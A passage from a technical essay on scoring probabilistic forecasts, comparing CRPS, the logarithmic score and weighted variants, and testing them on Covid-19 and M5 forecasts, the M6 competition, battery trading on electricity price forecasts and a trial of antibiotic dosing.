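Proper scores agree in one other case, which Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, take from Nau (1985). Let G be the true distribution, H a wrong one, and F a mixture of the two. Every proper score then rates F at least as good as H on average. Under a proper score, F does at least as well as H when outcomes come from F, and H does at least as well as F when they come from H. Because outcomes from F are a blend of outcomes from G and H, F must also do at least as well as H on outcomes from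 G. Few real comparisons have this form, because one forecaster's spread is usually too wide and another's too narrow, so neither forecast is a mixture of the other and the truth.

### Too wide or too narrow

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, worked out which errors the common scores penalize less. They compared a forecast that stretches the true distribution by some factor with one that shrinks it by the same factor. The shrunken forecast always has the better expected CRPS, whatever the distribution's shape.

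The proof uses the amount by which a forecast F falls short of the truth G on CRPS, which is d(F, G) = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx. Swapping F and G leaves this distance unchanged. Stretching both by a factor of two doubles it, because the same vertical gaps between the curves now extend over twice the length. Write G₂ for the truth stretched by two and G½ for the truth shrunk by two. Then

d(G₂, G) = d(G, G₂) = 2 d(G½, G)

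so the forecast that is twice too wide loses exactly twice as much as the one that is twice too narrow. In the running example, the losses are 0.092 for the wide forecaster and 0.046 for the narrow one.

The logarithmic score usually has the opposite asymmetry, penalizing forecasts that are too narrow more than those that are too wide. In the running example, the wide forecaster loses 0.318 relative to the truth and the narrow one loses 0.807. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the asymmetry has the same direction for stretched and shrunken exponential, Laplace, Weibull and gamma distributions. It reverses for the inverse gamma distribution, and for the Cauchy distribution the score penalizes both errors equally.

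CRPS penalizes a forecast equally for being too high or too low by the same amount, and so does the logarithmic score if the distribution is symmetric. If the distribution is skewed, the logarithmic score can penalize errors in one direction more than the other. On forecasts of Covid-19 deaths, which are typically skewed to the right, it gave better scores to forecasts shifted down than to those shifted up by the same amount.

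### Rankings in real contests

The US Covid-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of deaths in each state, one to four weeks ahead. Buchweitz and colleagues ranked ten leading entrants by the logarithmic score and by CRPS, using forecasts from April 2020 to March 2023. The four with the widest forecasts ranked on average two places higher on the logarithmic score than on CRPS, and none ranked lower on it. The four with the narrowest forecasts ranked on average 1.75 places higher on CRPS than on the logarithmic score, and none ranked lower on CRPS. SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete was sixth on the logarithmic score and second on CRPS, while OliverWyman-Navigator was fourth on the logarithmic score and eighth on CRPS. The hub's ensemble came first on both.

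The hub stores only quantiles, so the team had to turn each forecast into a density before computing the logarithmic score. Some of the changes in the rankings may come from that conversion.

The M5 Uncertainty Competition showed the same pattern. Almost 900 teams forecast nine quantiles of retail sales, and the organisers published the forecasts of the best 50. The logarithmic score ranked the widest of these forecasts higher than CRPS did, and the narrowest lower. However, the organisers had chosen the 50 with a scaled version of pinball loss, which is closely related to CRPS, so the sample may lack some wide forecasts that would have done well on the logarithmic score.

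A test on 30 climate models is cleaner because it varied only the spread. Researchers compared each model's simulated summer temperature extremes with observations at 3,055 locations, after shifting each simulated distribution to match the observed mean. Where a model's spread was too wide, making it too narrow by the same factor improved the average CRPS distance for all 30 models. Where the spread was too narrow, making it too wide by the same factor improved the average distance under the logarithmic score for all 30. The asymmetry can therefore occur even when the forecast and the truth have different shapes.

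CRPS also gives more weight to series that vary more, because it is measured in the units of the outcome. Suppose two series are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. Forecaster A is correct except for stating half the true standard deviation of the first series, and forecaster B is correct except for stating half that of the second. Their expected logarithmic scores are equal, but A's total expected CRPS is 0.046 worse than that of a perfect forecast, and B's is 0.46 worse. A forecaster can also improve an average CRPS by skipping the most variable series. Missing forecasts are common. In one evaluation of the hub, only 28 of 71 forecasters submitted full forecasts for at least 60% of the weeks.

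### Hedging

Buchweitz and colleagues point out that proper scores are guaranteed to encourage honest forecasts only from forecasters who are certain of the distribution. A forecaster who might be wrong has a reason to lean towards the error that the score penalizes less.

Suppose a forecaster knows from a long record that an outcome has been normally distributed with standard deviation 1, but thinks the standard deviation is about to change to either 2 or 0.5, with equal probability. If the forecaster must state a normal distribution with the correct mean, the best standard deviation is 1.46 under the logarithmic score and 1.15 under CRPS. CRPS penalizes narrow forecasts less than the logarithmic score does, but its best value is still above 1 because errors on the CRPS scale are larger when the outcome is more variable.

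This hedging is weaker than misreporting a belief. The forecaster in the example believes in an even mixture of two normal distributions, and reporting that mixture is the best strategy under both scores. The incentive to adjust the spread arises in two common situations, when the forecaster cannot describe the possible change in detail and when a model or a contest's format allows only one family of distributions.

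### When costs reverse the ranking

Which of two wrong forecasts is better depends on the user's costs, as it did for the two firms that held reserves. A user who pays 9 for each unit of shortage and 1 for each unit of surplus has a lower average cost with the narrow forecast (2.22, against 2.58 with the wide one). If the shortage cost rises to 99, the wide forecast is much better (4.65 against 7.21).

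CRPS therefore ranks the two forecasters as the first user would, and the logarithmic score ranks them as the second would. But the logarithmic score is not always the right choice when shortages are expensive. If the narrow forecaster instead stated a standard deviation of 0.63, its expected logarithmic score would be 1.717, slightly better than the wide forecaster's 1.737. Yet if a unit of shortage costs 999, relying on this new forecast would cost 11.7, while relying on the wide one would cost 6.2. Neither score includes the user's costs, so agreement with a particular user is partly luck.

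### Scores for a region of interest

Some evaluators keep a proper score but give more weight to the outcomes that matter most to them. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

This is ordinary CRPS with the integrand at each threshold z multiplied by a nonnegative weight w(z). To focus on high outcomes, the evaluator can set w(z) to 1 above some level and 0 below it. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) describes software that adds scores of this kind to an existing package for the statistical language R.

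Friedli, Gautier and colleagues (2025), in *CRPS-Based Targeted Sequential Design with Application in Chemical Space*, used the threshold-weighted CRPS to search for molecules with a property above a target value. Their model predicts a distribution for each untested molecule. Under one of their rules, they next test the molecule with the highest expected score, because the model is most uncertain there about values above the target. Suppose the target is 0 and the forecast is normal with standard deviation 2. If the forecast mean is −3 and the outcome is 3, the model has missed a good molecule and the threshold-weighted score is 2.89. If the mean is 3 and the outcome is −3, it is 1.99. Ordinary CRPS is 4.87 in both cases.

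The quantile-weighted CRPS puts the weight on quantile levels instead:

qwCRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ v(τ) PL(q(τ), y; τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

which is the pinball form of CRPS with a weight v(τ) added. Setting v(τ) = τ² emphasizes the upper tail, and (1 − τ)² emphasizes the lower one. Taveeapiradeecharoen and Arwatchanakarn (2025), in *Forecasting Thai inflation from univariate Bayesian regression*, chose this score because underestimating inflation costs more than overestimating it. Their better models handled the risk of unusually low inflation well, but surges in inflation remained hard to forecast.

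Evaluators can also adapt the logarithmic score. The censored likelihood score treats all outcomes at or below a threshold r as a single event. It equals −log f(y) if the outcome y is above r, and −log F(r) otherwise.

The table applies several of these scores to the three forecasters, with an outcome that is standard normal and a threshold of 2.

| Expected cost or score | Calibrated | Narrow | Wide |
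|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, shortage 9 and surplus 1 | 1.75 | 2.22 | 2.58 |
| Cost, shortage 99 and surplus 1 | 2.67 | 7.21 | 4.65 |
| CRPS | 0.564 | 0.610 | 0.656 |
| Logarithmic score | 1.419 | 2.226 | 1.737 |
| CRPS on thresholds above 2 | 0.0084 | 0.0085 | 0.0208 |
| Censored likelihood above 2 | 0.109 | 0.267 | 0.222 |

The two tail scores disagree even though both are proper and use the same threshold. The narrow forecaster puts the chance of an outcome above 2 at 0.003%, when it is really 2.3%. The threshold-weighted CRPS squares the gap between the two probabilities, which gives only 0.0005 at that threshold, so the narrow forecaster scores almost as well as the calibrated one. The wide forecaster puts the chance at 15.9%, which gives 0.0185. Raising the threshold does not help, because the narrow forecaster's gap is smaller than the wide forecaster's at every threshold above 1. A user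 who pays 99 for each unit of shortage would choose badly by relying on this score.

Quantile weights suit such a user better, since each level τ corresponds to a cost ratio. But the weight has to be concentrated far in the upper tail to change the ranking here. The narrow forecaster has the lower pinball loss at every level from about 0.04 to 0.96, except for a tie at the median, and it still ranks ahead under v(τ) = τ². The wide forecaster ranks ahead if the weight counts only levels above 0.96.

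### An asymmetric CRPS

Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2020), in *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting*, built a score that penalizes forecasts more for missing in one direction. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, it is

∫ (F(u)² − c²)/T(u) du over u below y, plus

∫ ((1 − F(u))² − (1 − c)²)/T(u) du over u above y

where T(u) is (1 − c)² if F(u) is greater than c, and c² otherwise. The number c lies between 0 and 1 and sets the asymmetry, with 0.5 as the symmetric case. Values near 1 make under-prediction expensive.

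Suppose c = 0.95 and the forecaster gives a probability of 0.99 that the outcome will stay below a threshold u. If the outcome exceeds u, the penalty at that threshold is (0.9801 − 0.9025)/0.0025, or about 31. If the forecaster instead gives a probability of 0.01 and the outcome stays below u, the penalty is (0.9801 − 0.0025)/0.9025, or about 1.08. A certain and correct forecast scores −1 at every threshold, which would add up to minus infinity over the whole real line, so the team integrates over a bounded range.

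A policymaker who would have to introduce a stimulus if employment fell might worry most about forecasts that are too optimistic, and so choose a low c for the asymmetric score. Iacopini and colleagues compared 13 models of US employment growth one month ahead. Three scores each ranked a different model first: CRPS, the asymmetric score with c = 0.05, and the asymmetric score with c = 0.95. Around the collapse of the US oil price to −37.63 dollars a barrel in April 2020, one model's forecasts were too high, and for several days they scored worst at c = 0.05 and best at c = 0.95. The team had no data on how much errors harmed users, so it tried a range of values for c. An organiser who used the score would have to justify a particular value.

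### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people often ask who predicted it. Lerch and colleagues cite the economists praised for foreseeing the 2008 financial crisis and the Italian scientists convicted for not warning of the L'Aquila earthquake, who were acquitted in 2015. Judging forecasters this way creates the forecaster's dilemma described earlier for record-breaking weather.

In their simulation, the outcome is normal with variance 2/3 and a mean μ that is drawn anew each time from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, so the outcomes overall are standard normal. The perfect forecaster knows μ and states the right distribution. The unconditional forecaster always states the standard normal distribution. The extremist knows μ but adds 2.5 to it every time. The table gives average scores over 10,000 outcomes, then over the largest 5%, those above 1.64.

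| Forecaster | MAE, all outcomes | MAE, above 1.64 only | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, above 1.64 only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all outcomes but the best over the extreme ones. When the outcome is 2, μ averages only 0.67, because most of an extreme outcome is unpredictable. The perfect forecaster's typical point forecast is therefore 1.33 too low, and the extremist's is 1.17 too high. The extremist's point forecast exceeds 1.64 about 93% of the time, although only 5% of outcomes do, but evaluating only the extreme outcomes excludes nearly all of these false alarms.

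Scoring only some of the outcomes ranks forecasts in the same way as multiplying a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. If the true density is g(y), the forecast with the best expected score then has a density proportional to w(y)g(y). When w(y) is 1 above 1.64 and 0 below, a forecaster does best by stating with certainty that the outcome will exceed 1.64. In the threshold-weighted CRPS, the weight depends on the threshold z instead, and the evaluator scores every outcome. A forecaster who overstates the chance of exceeding 1.64 is therefore penalized whenever the outcome stays below it. The last column of the table shows the forecasters in the correct order again.

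Lerch and colleagues found the same problem in forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a model whose coefficients and volatility changed over time forecast growth one quarter ahead better than a simple autoregression, with a CRPS of 0.292 against 0.330. Over only the weakest tenth or so of quarters, the autoregression did slightly better, with 0.654 against 0.659. Under the threshold-weighted CRPS, the time-varying model was better again, with 0.052 against 0.062. Scores restricted to a subset of quarters also made all four models in the study look better at forecasting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

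### Weighted scores on small samples

Weighted scores solve the forecaster's dilemma, but they do not necessarily make the better forecast easier to identify. If no outcome in a sample exceeds the threshold r, the threshold-weighted CRPS is just ∫ (1 − F(z))² dz over z above r, which is smaller, and therefore better, for forecasts that give high outcomes less probability. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared a normal forecast with a better one that mixed the normal and true distributions. As they raised the threshold, their tests favored the mixture less often and the normal forecast more often.

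They found that weighting generally adds little statistical power. When one of two forecasts is exactly right, the difference in total logarithmic score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and a theorem by Neyman and Pearson shows that no test is more powerful than one based on that ratio. However, *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) reports a case where unweighted scores for several variables at once could not distinguish two forecasts, but most of the weighted scores could. The value of weighting probably depends on where the forecasts differ and how many outcomes fall there.

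Averaging ranks instead of scores can make the small-sample problem worse. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (2026) compares the true standard normal distribution with a forecast whose standard deviation is 0.85. On pinball loss at the 0.99 level, average ranks selected the narrow forecast with test sets of 4 and 28 outcomes, and the true distribution only with 100. The narrow forecast's 0.99 quantile is 1.98 and the true distribution's is 2.33, so the narrow forecast has the smaller loss on the roughly 97.6% of outcomes below 1.98 and a much larger loss on the rest. About half of all test sets of 28 contain no outcome above 1.98, and the narrow forecast has the better average rank on all of those.

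### One score or several

The strongest reason to fix one score in advance is that teams can predict how the choice will affect their results. A team with narrow forecasts can expect to look better on CRPS, and a team that sees the results first can choose the score that suits it. Forecasters also need to know what to aim for, as they do with point metrics. Testing many scores also makes false positives more likely. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is 23%, though it would be lower for related scores tested on the same data.

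A single score does not show why a forecast did well or badly. If a forecast does well on CRPS and badly on the logarithmic score, its spread may be too narrow, at least on some occasions. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) notes that fitting a model by CRPS is often more robust than fitting it by the logarithmic score when the model is wrong. Critics of the logarithmic score object that the total becomes infinite if a forecast gives zero density to even one outcome that occurs, while supporters answer that this makes forecasters think carefully about unlikely events. Economists often report several scores. For example, *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025), a study of macroeconomic forecasts, uses the logarithmic score, CRPS and weighted versions.

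Reporting several scores helps only if they are all proper. In Taggart and colleagues' simulation of product failures, CRPS and the logarithmic score both ranked the forecasters according to what each knew. An improper score ranked a deliberately pessimistic forecaster first, by a statistically significant margin.

An organiser can combine the two approaches by naming one score in advance to decide the ranking and reporting others to help explain the result. If the users' costs are known, the organiser can choose the ranking score's quantile weights to reflect them. Publishing the forecasts also lets users with different costs rescore them. Buchweitz and colleagues could test their theory on the Covid-19 and M5 forecasts only because the organisers had published them.

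## Whether better distributional scores bring better decisions

The arguments for scoring the whole distribution and for scoring by cost both depend on the assumption that people with better distributions make better decisions. In a 1993 essay on what makes a weather forecast good, Allan Murphy distinguished a forecast's quality from its value. RMSE, CRPS and the other scores measure quality, which is how well the forecast matches what happens. Value is what a user gains by acting on the forecast, so an accurate frost warning has no value to a farmer who cannot protect the crop.

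The proof that every user does best with the true distribution assumes that users can and do choose the best action. Practical limits can prevent this. For example, the user who pays 9 for each unit of shortage and 1 for each unit of surplus may have to hold a whole number of units in reserve. With the calibrated forecast, the best reserve is then 1 unit, at an expected cost of 1.83. The narrow forecast leads to the same reserve and the same cost, although its CRPS is 8% worse. With the wide forecast, the user holds 3 units, at an expected cost of 3.00.

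A better forecast may also fail to improve decisions if the decision rule is poor, as when a user always adds the same safety margin. Some improvements are too small to change anyone's choice.

Even when a better forecast does lead to better actions, the benefit can be hard to detect. If the reserve can be any size, the calibrated forecast saves its user an average of 0.46 per decision compared with the narrow one. But the narrow forecast is cheaper about three-quarters of the time, because the outcome is low and its user holds less surplus. The calibrated forecast's savings come from the few large outcomes. The average saving takes about 90 decisions to reach two standard errors, while the difference in the two forecasts' CRPS does so after about 30 outcomes.

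### Forecasts and portfolios in the M6 competition

The M6 competition tested the link between forecast quality and value by collecting forecasts and decisions from the same people. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues note in *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) that none of the five earlier contests had explicitly measured how forecasts help decisions. The organisers of the M5 retail contest, for example, could have calculated the cost of holding stock and of running out.

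The M6 competition covered 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a single share. In twelve rounds, held every four weeks from March 2022, teams stated the probability that each asset's return would fall in the lowest fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on. They also submitted a portfolio, with positive weights for assets they expected to rise and negative weights for those they expected to fall. If a team did not send a new entry, the organisers reused its previous one. The prizes totalled $300,000.

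The organisers graded the probabilities with the ranked probability score, which is the counterpart of CRPS for ordered groups:

RPS = (1/5) Σ (Fⱼ − Oⱼ)², with j running from 1 to 5

Here Fⱼ is the stated probability that the asset finishes in group j or lower, and Oⱼ is 1 if it did and 0 otherwise. A team that gives every group a probability of 0.2 scores 0.24 when the asset finishes in the highest or lowest group, 0.12 in the groups next to them, and 0.08 in the middle. The average across the five groups is 0.16, which was the benchmark.

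The organisers scored each portfolio by dividing its total return by the standard deviation of its daily returns, so teams gained nothing by simply taking larger risks. The benchmark portfolio held equal amounts of all 100 assets.

Of the 163 teams that competed from the first round, 38 beat the forecasting benchmark, 47 beat the investment benchmark and 11 beat both. If the two abilities were unrelated, about 11 teams (38 × 47/163) would be expected to beat both. Among the 138 teams whose forecasts differed from the benchmark, the correlation between forecasting and investment scores was 0.04. The best forecasters tended to have relatively inefficient portfolios, and the best investors' forecasts varied widely in accuracy. Makridakis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 among the top 20% of teams by combined rank, but selecting teams this way distorts the correlation between the two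 scores.

The link may be weak partly because few teams had forecasts good enough to be useful. The median team scored 0.162, slightly worse than the forecasting benchmark. Eleven teams beat both benchmarks, but none of them improved on the forecasting benchmark by more than 2.2%. Even the 38 teams that forecast better than the benchmark were overconfident, since outcomes they gave a probability above 0.3 happened less often than they predicted.

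The investment score was also very noisy. A team with no skill would have independent daily returns that average zero. Over the contest's 240 or so trading days, the standard deviation of its total return would be √240, or about 15.5, times that of a single day, so its score would have a standard deviation of about 15.5. The actual scores had a standard deviation of 9.8 across teams, so luck could account for all of the differences between them. Even if the teams' results were independent, a correlation of 0.04 among 138 teams would have a 95% interval of about −0.13 to 0.21, so a modest link is still possible.

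Many teams also seem not to have based their portfolios on their forecasts, since they did not invest more in the assets they forecast more accurately. Only 26 of the 163 teams made a new submission in every round, and 39 submitted once. The forecasts also gave separate probabilities for each asset, so they did not show which assets tend to fall together, which an investor needs to know. M6 is therefore good evidence that forecasting skill does not automatically lead to good investments, but weak evidence about how much a good joint distribution would help someone who used it well.

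### Battery trading with electricity price forecasts

When a program trades on forecasts by a fixed rule, we know the forecasts were used. In *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, Lipiecki and Weron (2026) tested forecasts of the next day's hourly prices in Germany, Poland and Spain on every day from 2021 to 2025. They compared nine versions of foundation models, which are large forecasters pretrained on many data sets and used here without further training, with two models designed for electricity prices. LEAR+CP is a linear regression that sets the spread of its forecasts from its own past errors. DDNN-JSU is a neural network that outputs the parameters of a flexible, possibly skewed distribution.

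The program runs a 1 MWh battery that loses 5% of the energy when charging and 5% when discharging. Each day it uses the median forecasts to choose an hour to buy electricity and a later hour to sell, and trades only if the predicted profit exceeds a fixed cost of €25. The "unlimited" strategy accepts the market price, while the quantile strategy sets price limits. At the 50% setting, for example, the program buys only if the price is at or below the forecast's 0.75 quantile and sells only if the price is at or above the 0.25 quantile, and the exchange carries out both trades or neither. The 90% setting uses the 0.95 and 0.05 quantiles, so it rejects fewer trades.

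The German results for nine of the eleven models are below, in order of CRPS. Errors are in euros per MWh and profits are five-year totals in thousands of euros.

| Model | MAE | RMSE | CRPS | Profit, unlimited | Profit, 90% setting | Profit, 50% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 12.59 | 22.59 | 9.15 | 131.9 | 121.0 | 80.8 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 12.81 | 22.74 | 9.33 | 132.7 | 125.9 | 85.4 |
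| TabPFN-2 | 12.62 | 22.65 | 9.55 | 131.7 | 120.3 | 78.4 |
| DDNN-JSU | 14.58 | 24.96 | 10.70 | 130.4 | 122.8 | 86.1 |
| Chronos-2 | 16.13 | 27.00 | 11.80 | 129.7 | 122.3 | 85.5 |
| Mitra+CP | 15.69 | 25.69 | 12.08 | 126.6 | 107.9 | 61.0 |
| LEAR+CP | 15.93 | 26.67 | 12.23 | 128.8 | 115.0 | 74.3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 18.79 | 31.32 | 14.26 | 124.3 | 98.6 | 56.9 |
| Moirai-2 | 21.84 | 35.79 | 16.20 | 121.8 | 115.9 | 72.4 |

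The three TabPFN models, trained only on synthetic data, had the lowest MAE, RMSE and CRPS in all three markets. Moirai-2, which led the LiveHouse-TS benchmark on CRPS in June 2026, had the worst CRPS in all three. It was the only foundation model in the test that could not use the published forecasts of demand and renewable generation.

Below the top four, the metrics give different rankings. In Germany, Chronos-2 scored worse than Mitra+CP and LEAR+CP on both MAE and RMSE but better on CRPS, and it earned more than either under every strategy. Choosing among these three by RMSE would have meant picking Mitra+CP, the least profitable of them.

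The next table shows how closely each metric's ranking of all eleven models matches their ranking by profit, calculated from the published results. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Market | Unlimited: MAE | Unlimited: RMSE | Unlimited: CRPS | 50% setting: MAE | 50% setting: RMSE | 50% setting: CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
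| Poland | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Spain | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

CRPS matches profit best in every comparison, which is some of the clearest evidence for distributional scores. However, the comparisons include only eleven models, several of them closely related, and the three markets cover the same years. The result for the unlimited strategy is also odd, because that strategy uses only the median of each forecast. CRPS may simply have been a better guide to the overall quality of these models.

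Profits differed much less than scores. In Germany, TabPFN-3 had a CRPS 14.5% lower than DDNN-JSU, but its profit was only 1% higher under the unlimited strategy and 6% lower at the 50% setting. DDNN-JSU earned the most at the 50% and 60% settings in all three markets. A better forecast could have added little profit, at least in Germany, where the best unlimited strategy earned 92.5% of what a trader with perfect knowledge of the prices could have made. In Spain it earned 83.3%.

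TabPFN-2 and TabPFN-3 had nearly the same RMSE in Germany (22.65 and 22.59), but TabPFN-2's CRPS was 4% worse. TabPFN-3 earned more under five of the six strategies, though never by much more than 3%. In Spain, TabPFN-3 had the better CRPS, but TabPFN-2 had the better RMSE and earned more under all six strategies.

Every model earned less in total with price limits than without them, in all three markets. The limits avoided some large losses and generally raised the average profit per trade, but they also blocked many profitable trades. A battery owner who cares only about total profit needs just a good point forecast of the expected price in each hour, because profit is linear in prices. The distribution matters only to someone who wants to limit risk.

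### When profit rewards a wrong forecast

Hirsch and Ziel (2026) show in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* that profits from price limits are a poor measure of forecast quality. They prove that the price-limit strategy can reward a forecaster for overstating the spread.

Suppose the price averages €50 in the cheap hour and €100 in the expensive one. The two prices are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of €10. The trader uses the 50% setting, and energy losses and costs are zero.

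| Stated standard deviation | Buy at or below | Sell at or above | Chance that the trade goes through | Average profit if it does | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53.4 | 96.6 | 40% | 61.9 | 24.7 |
| 10 (correct) | 56.7 | 93.3 | 56% | 58.5 | 32.9 |
| 20 | 63.5 | 86.5 | 83% | 53.5 | 44.5 |

The forecaster who doubles the true spread earns the trader 35% more than the one who states it correctly. Nearly every trade between these two hours is profitable, so a forecast that lets more trades through earns more. The decision rule is at fault because it sets the limits at fixed quantiles however far apart the two prices are. A trader who used the correct distribution to find the best limits would set them so loosely that almost every trade went through. When the average prices are closer together and prices are more volatile, overstating the spread can reduce profit because it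 lets through more trades that lose money.

Lipiecki and Weron acknowledge that profits under the quantile strategy are not a proper score. DDNN-JSU's lead at the cautious settings could therefore reflect wider distributions instead of better ones.

Better optimisation does not remove the problem entirely. The operator of a battery that fills or empties in one hour, and trades once a day, needs to know only which hour will be cheapest and which later hour will be most expensive. A forecast that gets those two hours right lets the operator earn the maximum, even if it is badly wrong about the other 22. The same forecast could lead the operator of a four-hour battery to trade at the wrong times.

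Hirsch and Ziel also tested seven forecasts on German prices from the end of 2018 through 2023. Their program simulated many possible price paths from each forecast and chose the trades that looked best across them, instead of using fixed quantiles. When the aim was to maximize expected profit, the three models with the best scores earned the most. All three were versions of a regression that predicts the whole distribution of each hour's price. They had an RMSE of 27.7 and a CRPS of 10.8, while the next-best models had RMSEs above 30 and CRPS values above 13.

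The ranking changed when the aim was to protect against bad days. The program then maximised the average profit over the worst 10%, 25% or 50% of simulated outcomes, which is expected shortfall applied to profits. At 10% and 25%, the most profitable forecasts came from LEAR-BS, a linear model that adds resampled past errors to its point forecast.

But LEAR-BS understated the risk. At the strictest setting, a one-hour battery's results should have fallen below the model's VaR on 10% of days, but they did so on about 32%, compared with about 19% for the better-scoring regression. A cautious owner who relied on LEAR-BS would have earned more by taking much more risk than they wanted, so total profit is the wrong measure of how well the forecast served that owner.

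The three versions of the regression have identical MAE, RMSE and CRPS because they predict the same distribution for each hour. They differ in how they link the hours. One version treats the hours as independent, and its results fell below its VaR on about 24% of days, against 19% for the two that model the correlations. Correlation affects a battery's risk because its profit depends on the difference between two prices, but CRPS scores each hour separately and so does not reflect it. The energy score, which evaluates all 24 hours together, separates the independent version from the other two only slightly, at 65.0 against 62.7.

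Hirsch and Ziel recommend evaluating forecasts first with proper scores, then with checks that match the user's aim, and then by profits. They consider agreement among the three strong evidence for a model, and say disagreement helps locate its weaknesses.

### A trial of model-informed antibiotic dosing

A randomised trial can test whether decisions based on forecasts help patients. *Model-informed precision dosing of beta-lactam antibiotics and ciprofloxacin in critically ill patients* (Ewoldt, Abdulla and colleagues, 2022) reports such a trial, run in eight Dutch hospitals between 2018 and 2021. All patients started on standard doses of ciprofloxacin or a beta-lactam, the family of antibiotics that includes penicillin. For half of them, the team then measured drug levels, used Bayesian forecasting to predict exposure, and recommended a dose. For the rest, doctors followed local guidelines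 and could adjust doses as they saw fit. The analysis included 388 patients.

| Outcome | Model-informed dosing | Standard dosing |
|---|---|---|
| Median stay in intensive care | 10 days | 8 days |
| Deaths within 28 days | 26.5% | 24.6% |
| Exposure target reached on day 1, before any dose change | 55.6% | 60.9% |
| Exposure target reached on day 3 | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| Exposure target reached on day 5 | 60% | 50% |

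None of these differences was statistically significant, and the day-5 comparison included only 108 patients. After adjustment for other illnesses, stays in intensive care were 16% longer with model-informed dosing, with a 95% interval from 4% shorter to 41% longer. The team designed the trial to detect a cut from seven days to six, or 14%, so the result is fairly strong evidence against a benefit of that size. The evidence against a benefit for exposure is weaker, because the interval for day 3 includes a rise from 60% to about 71% in the share of patients who reached the target.

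The forecasts had limited opportunity to help. Doctors typically took the first blood sample about 20 hours after treatment began, and a recommendation could take another 12 hours, while the median course of antibiotics lasted about four days. The first recommendation was to change the dose for only 38% of patients in the model-informed group. Across the two groups, 59 patients had bacteria that were naturally resistant to the antibiotic under study, so a better dose could hardly have helped them.

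In *Exploring the Impact of Model-Informed Precision Dosing on Procalcitonin Concentrations*, Dräger, Ewoldt and colleagues (2024) looked for an effect on a blood marker of bacterial infection in 351 of the patients. They found no significant difference between the groups on days 1, 3 or 5, but suggested that the variety of patients and the trial's design might have hidden one.

Their data also show why reaching an exposure target may not improve survival. Within 28 days, 17% of patients who were below the target on day 1 had died, compared with 28% of those who reached it and 43% of those far above it. High exposure probably did not cause most of these deaths. The sickest patients are more likely to die, and they often have high drug levels because their failing kidneys clear the drug slowly.

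Woodward also suggests that the lack of benefit may have arisen because the inputs to the dose calculation were too uncertain to support reliable decisions. We can't tell how important this was without an analysis of how much each input contributed.

The trial compared model-based dosing with standard dosing, so it does not show whether RMSE or a distributional score is better for choosing a model. Beta-lactams are also generally thought to have a wide therapeutic window, so a precise forecast of overexposure risk is probably less useful for them than for vancomycin or chemotherapy. In simulations of those treatments, full posteriors gave more reliable risk estimates than MAP estimates.

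A direct test would randomly assign patients to one of two models with similar RMSE but different calibration, and set their doses with a rule that uses the predicted probabilities. The two vancomycin models in the earlier example predict the same exposure before any blood sample, so a rule that aims for the middle of the target range would give both groups the same first dose. The doses would differ only after that sample.
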